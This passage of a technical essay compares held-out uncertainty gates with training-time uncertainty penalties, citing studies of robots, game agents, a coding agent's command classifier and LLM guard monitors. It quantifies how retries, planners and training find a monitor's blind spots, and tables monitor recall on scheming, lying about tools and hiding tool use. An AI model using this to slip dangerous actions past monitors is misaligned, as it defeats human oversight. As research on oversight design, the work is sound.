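The same reasoning applies to a gate, with a proposed action in place of the model and a score below the threshold in place of a passed test. A rejection uses up some of the mentor's time instead of a training run, so the system can tolerate many rejections.

Suppose N harmful plans lie in territory unfamiliar to a learned model. The model predicts a reward of 10 for each, but each is really worth −5. The best familiar plan is worth 6, which the model predicts correctly. The uncertainty score has an independent 1% chance of missing each unfamiliar plan, and it raises no false alarms. Training subtracts 8 points from the predicted reward of any plan with a high uncertainty score.

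With the penalty, an unfamiliar plan that the score catches is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the policy prefers the familiar plan. But a plan that the score misses keeps its predicted reward of 10. The policy behaves safely only if the score catches all N plans, so it does harm with probability

1 − 0.99^N

Without the penalty, the policy prefers any of the N plans to the familiar one and picks among them without regard to the score. The gate then catches the chosen plan 99% of the time.

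| Harmful plans, N | Harm with penalty | Harm with held-out gate | Hand-offs with held-out gate | Mentor cost at which both do equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 99% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 99% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% | 99% | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | 99% | 11.0 |

For the last column, assume that the mentor carries out the familiar plan, worth 6, and charges a cost c. If the score misses the policy's first choice, both arrangements do the same harm. They differ only if the score catches it. The gate then calls the mentor, which gives 6 − c. The penalty instead sends the policy on to the other N − 1 plans, and if the score has missed any of them, the result is −5 instead of 6, a loss of 11. The two arrangements are equally good when

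c = 11 × (1 − 0.99^(N−1))

With ten harmful plans, the penalty is better once using the mentor loses more than 0.95 in value, about a sixth of what the task is worth. With a thousand, that loss would have to reach 11, nearly twice the task's value. Any penalty above 4 gives the same figures, because it rules out every plan the score flags.

At a hand-off rate of 99%, the mentor does almost all the work. The mentor's share is much smaller if harmful plans are available only occasionally. If they exist in one task out of twenty, and the policy handles the other nineteen well, the gate hands over about 5% of all tasks and lets harm through in 0.05%. A penalized policy facing a thousand such plans would do harm in 5% of all tasks. The break-even costs stay the same.

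Nobody can look up N for a real system, because it counts only the plans that training can reach, and it counts them fully only if the score's errors on them are independent. If a thousand plans all exploit the same ten weaknesses in the score, N is closer to ten than to a thousand.

### Measuring the pressure in bits

Information theory gives a more general measure. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who computes many noisy estimates and reports only one. They prove that the average error of the reported estimate is at most

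σ√(2I)

Here σ describes the size of the noise in each estimate, and I is the mutual information between the estimates and the analyst's choice, which measures how strongly the choice depends on them. If the analyst decides in advance what to report, I is zero and there is no bias. If the estimates differ only by noise and the analyst reports the highest of m, then I = log m, which gives the previous section's bound for picking the best of K candidates.

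A policy that ignores the uncertainty score uses zero bits of information about it. The score still misses some plans, but no more often among the chosen plans than among the rest. Picking the best of 16 uses 4 bits, which allows a bias of at most 2.35σ. For independent normal errors, the actual bias is about 1.77σ. A random pick from the best four of the 16 uses only 2 bits, which lowers the bound to 1.67σ.

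Training can use far more bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines about cheaper ways to fine-tune language models, estimates that policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, absorbs roughly one bit per episode, because each episode ends with a single reward. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, or about 5.3 million bits by this estimate. If a model's reward includes an uncertainty penalty, some of the bits it absorbs concern the uncertainty score.

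This comparison measures how much room each process has to exploit the score, not how much damage it does. An episode can supply less than one bit, and most of the bits may concern the task. Putting 5.3 million bits into Russo and Zou's formula gives a bound of about 2,700σ, which is far too loose to predict anything.

### When the reward estimate and the score share an error

A policy can favour plans whose uncertainty score is too low, even if training never used the score. Without an uncertainty penalty, training favours plans whose reward the learned model overestimates. If the gap in the data that causes the overestimate also makes the score too low, the gate will miss more of the chosen plans than it would in a random sample.

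Suppose the score misses the policy's first choice 30% of the time but still misses only 1% of the other unfamiliar plans. The held-out gate then lets harm through in 30% of cases, thirty times as many as before, and hands over control in the other 70%. The penalized policy also does more harm. With N = 10, it does harm in 36% of cases instead of 9.6%.

The break-even mentor cost is still 0.95, because the two arrangements still differ only when the score catches the first choice. So in this example, a shared error is a reason to distrust the score in either role, but not to favour the penalty over the gate.

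Evaluators can share many errors even when nobody has optimized against them. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed a language model's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the verdicts of eight language-model judges on those answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Developers therefore have to measure shared error for each kind of task.

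The miss rate can also rise when developers install a better policy, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but the ones that remain are harder to detect. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o, a much stronger one.

Adjusting the threshold may fix part of this. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from the stronger of two language models more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each language model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about as many as expected by chance. A gate's threshold is therefore worth recalibrating after every change of policy, even if the score stays the same.

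### Retrying until the gate passes

Many systems let the agent try again after a rejection instead of calling the mentor at once. In the example with a thousand harmful plans, an agent that may propose up to 50 different plans gets one past the gate with probability

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

With a single attempt the figure was 1%. The policy hasn't changed, but the repeated attempts now search for the gate's errors.

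Retries look better when some of the attempts are good. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, t the probability that the gate accepts a right attempt, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that, if attempts at a task are independent, the probability of ending up with a right answer after at most N of them is

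(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and the second is the probability that the gate accepts any attempt. More attempts increase the second factor but don't change the first. With MacDermott's numbers, one attempt gives a right answer 9% of the time, a wrong answer 9% of the time, and a hand-off the other 82%. Ten attempts give 43% right answers, 43% wrong answers and 14% hand-offs, so retries replace most of the hand-offs with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

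Across many tasks, answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right, because the tasks that need many attempts are mostly the hard ones. Suppose the agent gets half of its attempts right on easy tasks, which make up half of all tasks, and can't solve the rest. The gate accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Then 75% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right, but only 2% of those accepted on the tenth, since by then the gate has already accepted an answer for almost all the easy tasks.

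Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming tasks. They generated 200 programs per task and submitted the first one that passed a basic set of tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and one that failed a more thorough set lost between 0 and 8 points. When wrong programs lost points, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts, and for weak models and large penalties it was zero.

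Developers have a practical reason to allow retries, since a gate with no mentor to take over can make a system worse. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs real software, where a language model scored the repairs. When the agent had one attempt, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected good repairs and nothing replaced them.

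The accepted attempts can also become training data, and then the gate is no longer held out. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates the share of accepted answers that are wrong when a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The share is about 1% if the model solves half of its problems, but about 50% if it solves only one in a hundred. Drawing more samples for each hard problem gives wrong answers more chances to pass the checker and enter the training set, and the next version of the model learns from them.

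Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system that limits retries. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A classifier checks risky commands before they run, filling the role an uncertainty score would. If it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, a person takes over.

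In an early evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous commands from real sessions. If an agent proposed three such commands in a row and the misses were independent, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test with 1,053 trials in which the classifier blocked 89%, which would lower the figure to 30%. The real risk could be lower, since the agent usually finds a safe alternative after a block, or higher, if it rephrases a command that the classifier has trouble judging.

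An agent that knows about a gate may also take it into account when it decides what to propose.

### Planners that minimize the score at runtime

Some systems plan while they run, using a learned model to compare many possible actions and then carrying out the one with the lowest predicted cost. If that cost includes the uncertainty score, the planner optimizes the score at every step, even if no policy was trained on it.

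Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, built a planner of this kind for a vehicle that has to avoid pedestrians. At each step it considers 11 short manoeuvres. Five networks each predict the probability of a collision twenty times, with different units switched off at random, and the variance of the hundred predictions serves as the uncertainty score. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

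200 × variance + 25 × average collision probability + 2 × time to the goal

Suppose one manoeuvre has a variance of 0.02, a collision probability of 0.10 and a time of 5. Its cost is 4 + 2.5 + 10 = 16.5. A slower one has no variance, a collision probability of 0.15 and a time of 6, and costs 15.75, so the planner chooses it. But if the first manoeuvre's variance were wrongly estimated at 0.005, its cost would be 13.5 and the planner would choose that one instead.

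Lütjens and colleagues chose this design because switching to a safety controller is often abrupt, which makes a vehicle uncomfortable and hard to predict. Their planner avoids uncertain regions in advance, so the safety controller is needed less often. In simulation, their planner had fewer collisions than one without the variance term when they added noise to the sensor readings or hid the obstacle's position or speed. When they dropped readings at random, the two planners had similar numbers of collisions.

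The score rose in all four of these conditions, but not significantly when the vehicle met uncooperative agents after training only with cooperative ones. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the networks may have generalized to this behaviour, or that the score understated the uncertainty. If it did, neither the planner nor a gate using the same score would have detected the danger.

Eleven options per step is a small search. The planners in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compare between 50 and 200 candidate action sequences, using a cost function with a weighted risk term. If all the candidates were harmful plans from the earlier example, a planner with the penalty of 8 would have a 39% chance of finding one that the score missed with 50 candidates, and an 87% chance with 200. Some planners search in several rounds, sampling each round near the best candidates from the last, which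 makes the search more like training. But a planner still starts a new search at each step, whereas a trained policy keeps any exploit it has learned.

A planner also needs more than accuracy on average. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans it considers, and each additional plan might have the largest gap.

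A planner can reduce the risk by considering fewer strange plans. In *Back on Track* (2026), a monitor calls in a planner when a robot's ordinary policy gets into trouble. The planner draws candidates from around the action the policy proposes, varies them in directions common in the recorded data, and returns control after a few steps. This reduces how much the planner exploits errors in its learned model, but doesn't eliminate the problem. Since the planner acts as the mentor here, a mentor can also be misled by such errors.

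A gate behind a planner should use a different score from the one the planner minimizes. The planner picks the actions with the lowest scores, partly because of errors in the score, and a gate that uses the same score will repeat those errors when it checks the actions.

### Choosing policies and thresholds by their hand-off rate

Hand-offs are expensive and easy to count, so developers have good reason to prefer the policy that causes the fewest. But a low hand-off rate may mean either that the policy stays in situations it can handle or that the uncertainty score misses more of its mistakes.

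Suppose a developer trains 16 policies with different settings, and each proposes a harmful plan in 10% of tasks. The gate misses 10% of these plans on average, but the miss rate varies between policies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The policy with the fewest hand-offs is then the one with the most misses. If the miss rates are roughly normally distributed, that policy's miss rate averages about 15%, so choosing it raises harm from 1% of tasks to about 1.5%.

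Choosing a policy by its hand-off rate applies mild pressure compared with training on a penalty. One choice among 16 policies uses 4 bits, and Russo and Zou's bound limits the chosen policy's average miss rate to 17%. But the bits add up over repeated choices. Five rounds of choosing among 16 use up to 20 bits, as many as picking the best of about a million policies, and the bound rises to 26%. If the policies differ mainly in how often they propose harmful plans, choosing by hand-off rate can still help overall.

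Developers also adjust thresholds to reduce interruptions. Anthropic added a slower second check that reviews whatever the first check blocks. This cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless commands to 0.4%, but raised misses from 6.6% of dangerous commands to 17%. Anthropic could measure the rise in misses because it had collected dangerous commands from real sessions. A developer who counted only interruptions would have seen the improvement but not the additional misses.

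Choosing a threshold by real outcomes avoids this problem, but this requires some labelled cases. For the software-repair agent, Iyengar used known results on half of the tasks to choose a threshold for each permitted number of attempts. On the other half, these thresholds came within 0.33 percentage points of the best possible success rate, compared with 2.62 points for a fixed threshold of 0.5. To do the same for a gate in operation, developers have to check what happened in a sample of the cases it let through.

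## Does a gate left out of training fail more benignly?

A held-out gate misses some dangerous situations, but it may still fail more benignly than a penalty does. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Training did not favour policies with low uncertainty scores.
2. The gate's misses are unrelated to the situations in which the policy errs.
3. The hand-off comes while help is still possible, and the mentor is competent.
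4. Hand-offs are rare enough for the mentor to attend to each one.

If all four hold, failures are benign in several senses. The gate lets a bad action through now and then, rather than letting the same one through every time. Most trouble shows up as extra hand-offs, which take time, rather than as confident mistakes that nobody notices. The hand-off rate also stays informative, because the policy hasn't been trained to lower it. Suppose a warehouse robot normally hands over in 1% of its tasks, and the rate climbs to 8% in the week after someone changes the lights. The operators learn that something is wrong, perhaps before anything breaks. A steady 1% from a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty would be less reassuring, because training has favoured low uncertainty scores.

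The premise about training mostly holds, because developers can enforce it. The other premises often fail in experiments. In particular, a gate can miss exactly the situations in which the policy errs, even though nothing has been trained against it.

### What leaving the score out achieves

Keeping the score out of the reward removes most of the selection pressure on it, but training still affects it. Many gates compute the score from the policy's own action probabilities or internal features, and training on the task reward shapes both. If the policy never needed some information to earn its reward, its features may lack that information, in which case a score computed from them will lack it too.

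### The coin that no gate noticed

This happened in the video game CoinRun, where a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and every other outcome earns nothing. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent can succeed either by heading for the coin or by heading right. Agents tend to learn to head right. When the coin is somewhere else, they jump over it and run on to the wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent remains skilful but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

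In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained such an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, served as the mentor. After training the first agent, they added gates to it and tested each gate on 1,000 random seeds of the game with moved coins. Whenever a gate fired, the mentor chose the action for that one step.

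Five of the gates used the agent's action probabilities. They fired when the most likely action or the sampled action had a low probability or a low logit (the raw score that is converted into a probability), or when the probabilities were spread over many actions. The thresholds were percentiles of the values from the training environment.

All five gates beat the agent without help, even at low hand-off rates, and they did about equally well. But most hand-offs came at the far wall, after the agent had run past the coin. The gates rarely fired at the coin, although its position was the important change. Late help presumably still improved results because the mentor could sometimes go back to the coin.

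An operator who watched only the hand-off rate would not have noticed the change either. A threshold that 20% of steps crossed in training triggered hand-offs in about 20% of steps with moved coins, and the same pattern held for other percentiles.

Trinh and colleagues then tried two gates that scored the observation instead of the action. Both used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal observations into as small a sphere as possible, so that an observation far from the centre is likely to be an anomaly. The gate that took the raw game image as input barely improved on the first five, while the one that took the agent's internal features did clearly better.

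Yet a gate that fired at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than the five gates based on action probabilities and about as well as the Deep SVDD gates. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random hand-offs did well because they start early. If the hand-off rate is 10% and the agent needs 20 steps to reach the coin, the mentor acts at least once on the way in 88% of runs. The Deep SVDD gate that used the agent's features also fired throughout the level, but its hand-offs had no detectable connection to the coin.

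To find out how good a gate could be, they trained two more on the test environment, which developers can't normally do. Each used reinforcement learning to learn when to use the agent's action and when the mentor's. Both did far better than every other gate, and even better than the mentor playing alone.

| Input to the gate | Hand-off rate with the coin present | Hand-off rate with the coin absent |
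|---|---|---|
| Raw game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The gate that received the raw image learned to call the mentor when the coin appeared, while the gate that received the agent's features called the mentor near ledges. Many coins lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a gate that could not locate the coin.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn its reward without using the coin's location, so training did not push it to track the coin. The policy's mistake and the gate's miss therefore had the same cause. The gate missed the one situation that mattered even though nobody had trained the agent to keep its uncertainty score low. This is the same kind of shared error as in the previous section's example, but without a neat 30% miss rate.

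Using the raw image isn't enough. The image contained the coin, but the Deep SVDD gate had no basis for giving those few pixels more weight than the background. The successful image-based gate did, because it had trained on the test environment.

### The same comparison in nineteen environments

CoinRun is a single game, chosen because it misleads agents. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) therefore built YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deciding when to yield control and when to take it back. They tested 23 methods on 19 environments: grid mazes, video games and tasks for a simulated robot arm.

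Their measure subtracts a penalty for every step on which the mentor acts. The penalty is α times the mentor's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If the mentor typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, its average is 0.2. At α = 0.5, each mentor step subtracts 0.1, so handing over the whole task leaves 5 of the 10 points. Each method's final score combines its results over a range of values for α.

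Developers don't have the unfamiliar situations they would need to tune a gate, so Danesh and colleagues simulated them. They deliberately trained a weak agent on only a few of the training levels and let the finished agent, trained on the full set, act as its mentor there. Then they chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. A method tuned this way gave the best result in 14 of the 19 environments.

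No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Random hand-offs, with their rate tuned the same way, beat more sophisticated gates in several environments. Choosing thresholds by testing under the true conditions rarely helped much, so poor thresholds were not the main problem. Gates trained on the test environment did substantially better in 10 of the 19.

In 15 of the 19 environments, gates trained on the test environment did better when they received raw observations than when they received only the agent's features or action probabilities. The missing coin thus seems to be an extreme case of a common problem. An agent trained only to do a task by itself may not learn features that reveal when it needs help.

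The benchmark also casts doubt on switching to an anomaly detector. Deep SVDD had done better than action probabilities in CoinRun, but Danesh and colleagues found that simple scores based on action probabilities significantly outperformed it in 10 environments. The ranking may differ for other detectors or environments, because they tested no other anomaly detector and left out environments where their simulated conditions were too unlike the real ones.

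### Unfamiliar failures in language models

Developers of language models often use a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and flags unsafe behaviour. Such guards are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because commercial ones have trained on vast collections of known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guards on data that contained none of seven types of failure.

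They then added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of safe training conversations, relative to how much the safe ones vary. The other computes perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. They set every threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would exceed it. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for guards built on a 9-billion-parameter model.

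| Type of failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
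| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall from 39% to 45% across all conversations, including familiar ones, and from 31% to 38% across the seven unfamiliar types alone. This gain took little extra compute. In another family of models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and a detector did at least as well as a guard alone with about 20 times as many parameters.

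On three types of failure, however, every detector's recall stayed below 10%. The misses were concentrated in these types even though no model had been trained to evade the guards. An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than a single guard because its members' scores were so highly correlated. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can merge cases whose differences didn't matter in training, much as happened with the coin.

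### Confident failures and harmless surprises in robots

In robotics, a policy can fail while its behaviour looks steady. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a gate for policies that plan several actions ahead and revise the plan as they go. Successive plans overlap, so the gate can compare the actions they set for the same moments. It adds up the differences over the run and fires when the total exceeds a threshold.

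This gate caught nearly all failures in which a robot behaved erratically while closing a box, but only 44% of those in which the robot steadily did the wrong thing. Agia then added a vision-language model that watched video of the robot and judged whether the task was progressing. Together, the gate and the model caught 93% of the steady failures, but false alarms increased by 7%.

Gates that measure only how unfamiliar the scene looks have the opposite weakness. In one test, Agia changed the size and proportions of the box, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three gates that compared images with those from earlier successful runs caught every failure in this test, but also flagged every success. On the same runs, the best version of the gate that compares plans caught 99% of failures and flagged only 7% of successes.

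### Alarms that come too late

A gate is of little use if it fires after the damage is done. Agia's gates detect failures as they happen and don't aim to predict them. The same is largely true of FAIL-Detect, which learns its score from successful runs only. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FAIL-Detect, reports that alarms often coincide with a visible mishap, such as a part slipping from the gripper or a failed attempt to fold a towel.

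FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Those figures use the best of several scores in each setting, so a developer who had to pick one score beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

Some newer detectors fire earlier. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares alarm times with the estimated start of each failure. An established detector, SAFE-MLP, was late in three of four settings, in one by 27% of the run's length. The paper's own detector was slightly early in all four. These timings are averages over only the failures each detector caught, so a detector can look early because it misses the difficult cases. *ReAP* reports one detector with a long average lead that caught relatively few failures. In both papers, an AI model estimated when each failure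 began, which adds some error.

Knowing whether help could still have worked is more useful than knowing when the failure began. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated robot runs. They saved the state every few steps, returned to each saved state and tried several continuations. They counted a state as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, at least half of the continuations would succeed.

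One policy failed 66 of 481 tasks. If the policy could only carry on, just 14 of those 66 runs contained a recoverable state. That number rose to 34 when the arm could also perform a short scripted manoeuvre, in which it stops, lowers and releases anything it is holding, backs off, and lets the policy try again. In the other 32 runs, neither option was likely to work at any point, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have helped.

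Recovery often became impossible early. Where the manoeuvre could help, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 64 out of 220. One gate, which counts the steps since the arm last moved noticeably, fired at step 133 on average in failed runs. The gates were not uniquely slow, since alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures. A person or a better controller might be able to recover later than this fixed script. The script made matters worse for one weakened policy, where recoverable failures fell from 51 of 87 to 41.

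In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a balancing controller as the mentor for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The gate predicts whether this controller could bring the robot back to a stable standing position within three seconds. It fires when it predicts that recovery is unlikely or when the prediction is very uncertain, so it treats unknown states as unrecoverable.

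If the gate had been trained only on ordinary runs, it would have treated many harmless states as unknown. Feng, Singh and colleagues therefore trained another policy to push the simulated robot into states where the gate was uncertain, and recorded whether the balancing controller recovered. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states the gate recognized after strong pushes rose from 67% to 89%.

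They then tested the gate with two walking policies, one healthy and one with noisy and failing sensors. They ran 4,096 simulated trials in each condition below.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without gate | Falls with gate | Trials with a hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.30 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
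| Degraded | 0.30 seconds | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the healthy policy, the gate predicted every fall in advance. Under the strongest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a highly confident prediction. That is enough time for a balancing controller to act, but hardly enough for a remote supervisor. The remaining falls happened even though the gate had fired, so the main limit there was the balancing controller's ability to prevent them.

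The best result on missed failures comes from *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026). In 30,000 simulated runs with three frozen robot policies, only 29 failures occurred without the detector firing first. On average, the first alarm came after 11% to 22% of the permitted time, leaving most of it for recovery. The paper notes that these figures don't show how often the interventions were necessary. In a separate test on recorded runs of one policy, the detector caught 80% of failures with 2.0% false alarms, or 96% with 6.1%.

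### Mentors that cannot help

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used language models to help an agent cross a frozen lake, represented as a grid with holes in it. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and it trained on 8-by-8 grids. They calculated the uncertainty score by running the agent's network 100 times with different units switched off at random. If the score was too high, a language model received a description of the nearby squares and the agent's proposed move, then chose the move.

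On unfamiliar, smaller grids, the results depended almost entirely on the mentor.

| Mentor's size, in parameters | Average reward, 4 by 4 grid | Average reward, 7 by 7 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No mentor | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14 billion | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 32 billion | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 72 billion | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The gate fired on every step of every run in this table. It correctly flagged the small grids as unfamiliar, but it did not separate the steps that needed help from those that didn't. The experiment therefore shows the value of a good mentor, not of a selective gate. On new grids of the training size, where the agent already did well, no mentor improved results by more than 0.01. A mentor with 3 billion parameters lowered the average reward on the largest grids from 0.79 to 0.71.

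The mentor can also fail for the same reason as the gate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a single fault in sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the check on an action and the fallback behind it. If a dirty camera lens hides an obstacle, for example, the gate may let the robot drive on, and a fallback controller or a person relying on the same camera may steer into the obstacle too.

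### When hand-offs are too frequent

Extra hand-offs are benign only if someone has time for them. Suppose one supervisor oversees 20 robots that each do ten tasks an hour, and every hand-off takes three minutes. At a hand-off rate of 2%, the supervisor spends 12 minutes of each hour on them. If a change in the building raises the rate to 90%, they require nine hours of work every hour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alert overload as one way a monitor can fail. It recommends that developers specify a response, a deadline and a responsible person or system for each condition they monitor.

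Jumps of this size do occur. FAIL-Detect set its thresholds using successful runs in familiar conditions. When Xu, Nguyen and colleagues crumpled the towel or swapped it for one of a new colour, most versions of the gate did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Some of those runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis, but the operator could no longer use them to tell which runs would fail.

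The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the cost of each one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate this for a gate that stops the robot and restarts the task. They assign a cost of 1 to a restart and 0.1 to the time taken by a typical successful run. On the 481 tasks above, a failed run lasts 220 steps, so stopping it at step 133 saves 87 steps, or about 0.09. A false alarm costs about 1.24, because the robot needs a restart and a new attempt. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 caught failures.

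Let p be the share of runs that fail and d the share of failures that the gate catches. The gate breaks even when its false-alarm rate is

p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure)/(cost per false alarm)

Here the gate would have made the robot more efficient only if its false-alarm rate had been below 0.137/0.863 × 0.88 × 0.09/1.24, or about 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.3%, so the robot would have finished its tasks more efficiently without it. On the main benchmark tasks, the limit would have been only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy, even for a detector that recognized every failure at the first step.

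These figures assume that a failure only wastes time, since every failure in the study was a run that reached its time limit. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one restart, and an alarm at step 133 still prevented that damage, the break-even rate would rise to about 11% and the same gate would be worth using. A gate is also more useful when the policy fails often. On weakened policies, one detector gave a net benefit in three of six tests.

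A gate may never fire if developers choose its threshold by cost alone. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimize cost on one set of runs, five of eight combinations of gate and response raised no alarms on the next set. With such a gate, developers can't tell from a hand-off rate of zero whether conditions have changed.

A system can learn which requests for help are worthwhile instead of reacting to uncertainty alone. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained such a rule on records of how much past interventions helped and how well the robot progressed on its own. In exploration missions, the rule reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novice supervisors more support without making experts less effective.

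Developers can also teach a gate that a new situation is harmless. To measure false alarms, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 of these conversations to the detector's training data, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the gate caught as many unsafe conversations as before. Outside an experiment, someone first has to check that the new conversations are harmless, and they have to do this when hand-offs are most frequent.

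## What is lost when a policy never meets its gate in training?

A policy trained without a gate learns what to do when all its actions take effect, but after deployment the gate stops some of them. If the policy's plan leads through a state where the gate fires, the policy loses control, gets it back and tries the same plan again, because its training gave it no reason to take another route.

The clearest measurements of this mismatch come from safety filters, which override the policy without calling a mentor. Researchers have compared policies trained with and without the same filter.

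### Chattering

Chattering is a cycle in which the policy heads for a limit, the filter overrides it, and the policy heads for the limit again. Suppose a drone must not fly past the 1.00 m mark, but its policy learned to reach a target at 1.05 m. The policy moves the drone 4 cm towards the target at each step. If a step would cross the limit, the filter moves the drone back 3 cm instead. Starting at 0.95 m, the drone goes to 0.99, 0.96, 1.00, 0.97, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.95 m, then repeats the cycle. The filter overrides four of every seven steps.

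*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) reports chattering measured on a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. A model predictive safety filter simulates the drone's motion to check whether a safe route will still exist after the proposed action. If not, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that leaves one. The standard version minimizes only the next correction, so it lets the drone come very close to the limit and then corrects hard. With this version, the drone swung back and forth by 16.3 cm on average. A version that minimized corrections over the next ten steps intervened earlier and reduced the swing to 3.6 cm.

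Chattering can also weaken the filter's guarantee, which depends on the error of the simulated motion staying within a bound. Engineers may not have tested the model under such rapid reversals, and its error could exceed the bound during them.

A policy can drift to the edge of what the filter allows even if it trained with the filter. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, trace this to action aliasing, where the filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. Suppose the speed limit is 2 m/s and faster flight earns more reward. Training pushes the policy up from 1.9 m/s, but the filter changes proposals of 2.1, 5 and 50 m/s to 2 m/s. They all earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the policy back down.

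The common remedy is to subtract α times the squared size of the correction from the reward. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for a proposal of 5 m/s and only 0.001 for one of 2.1 m/s.

### A drone trained with and without its filter

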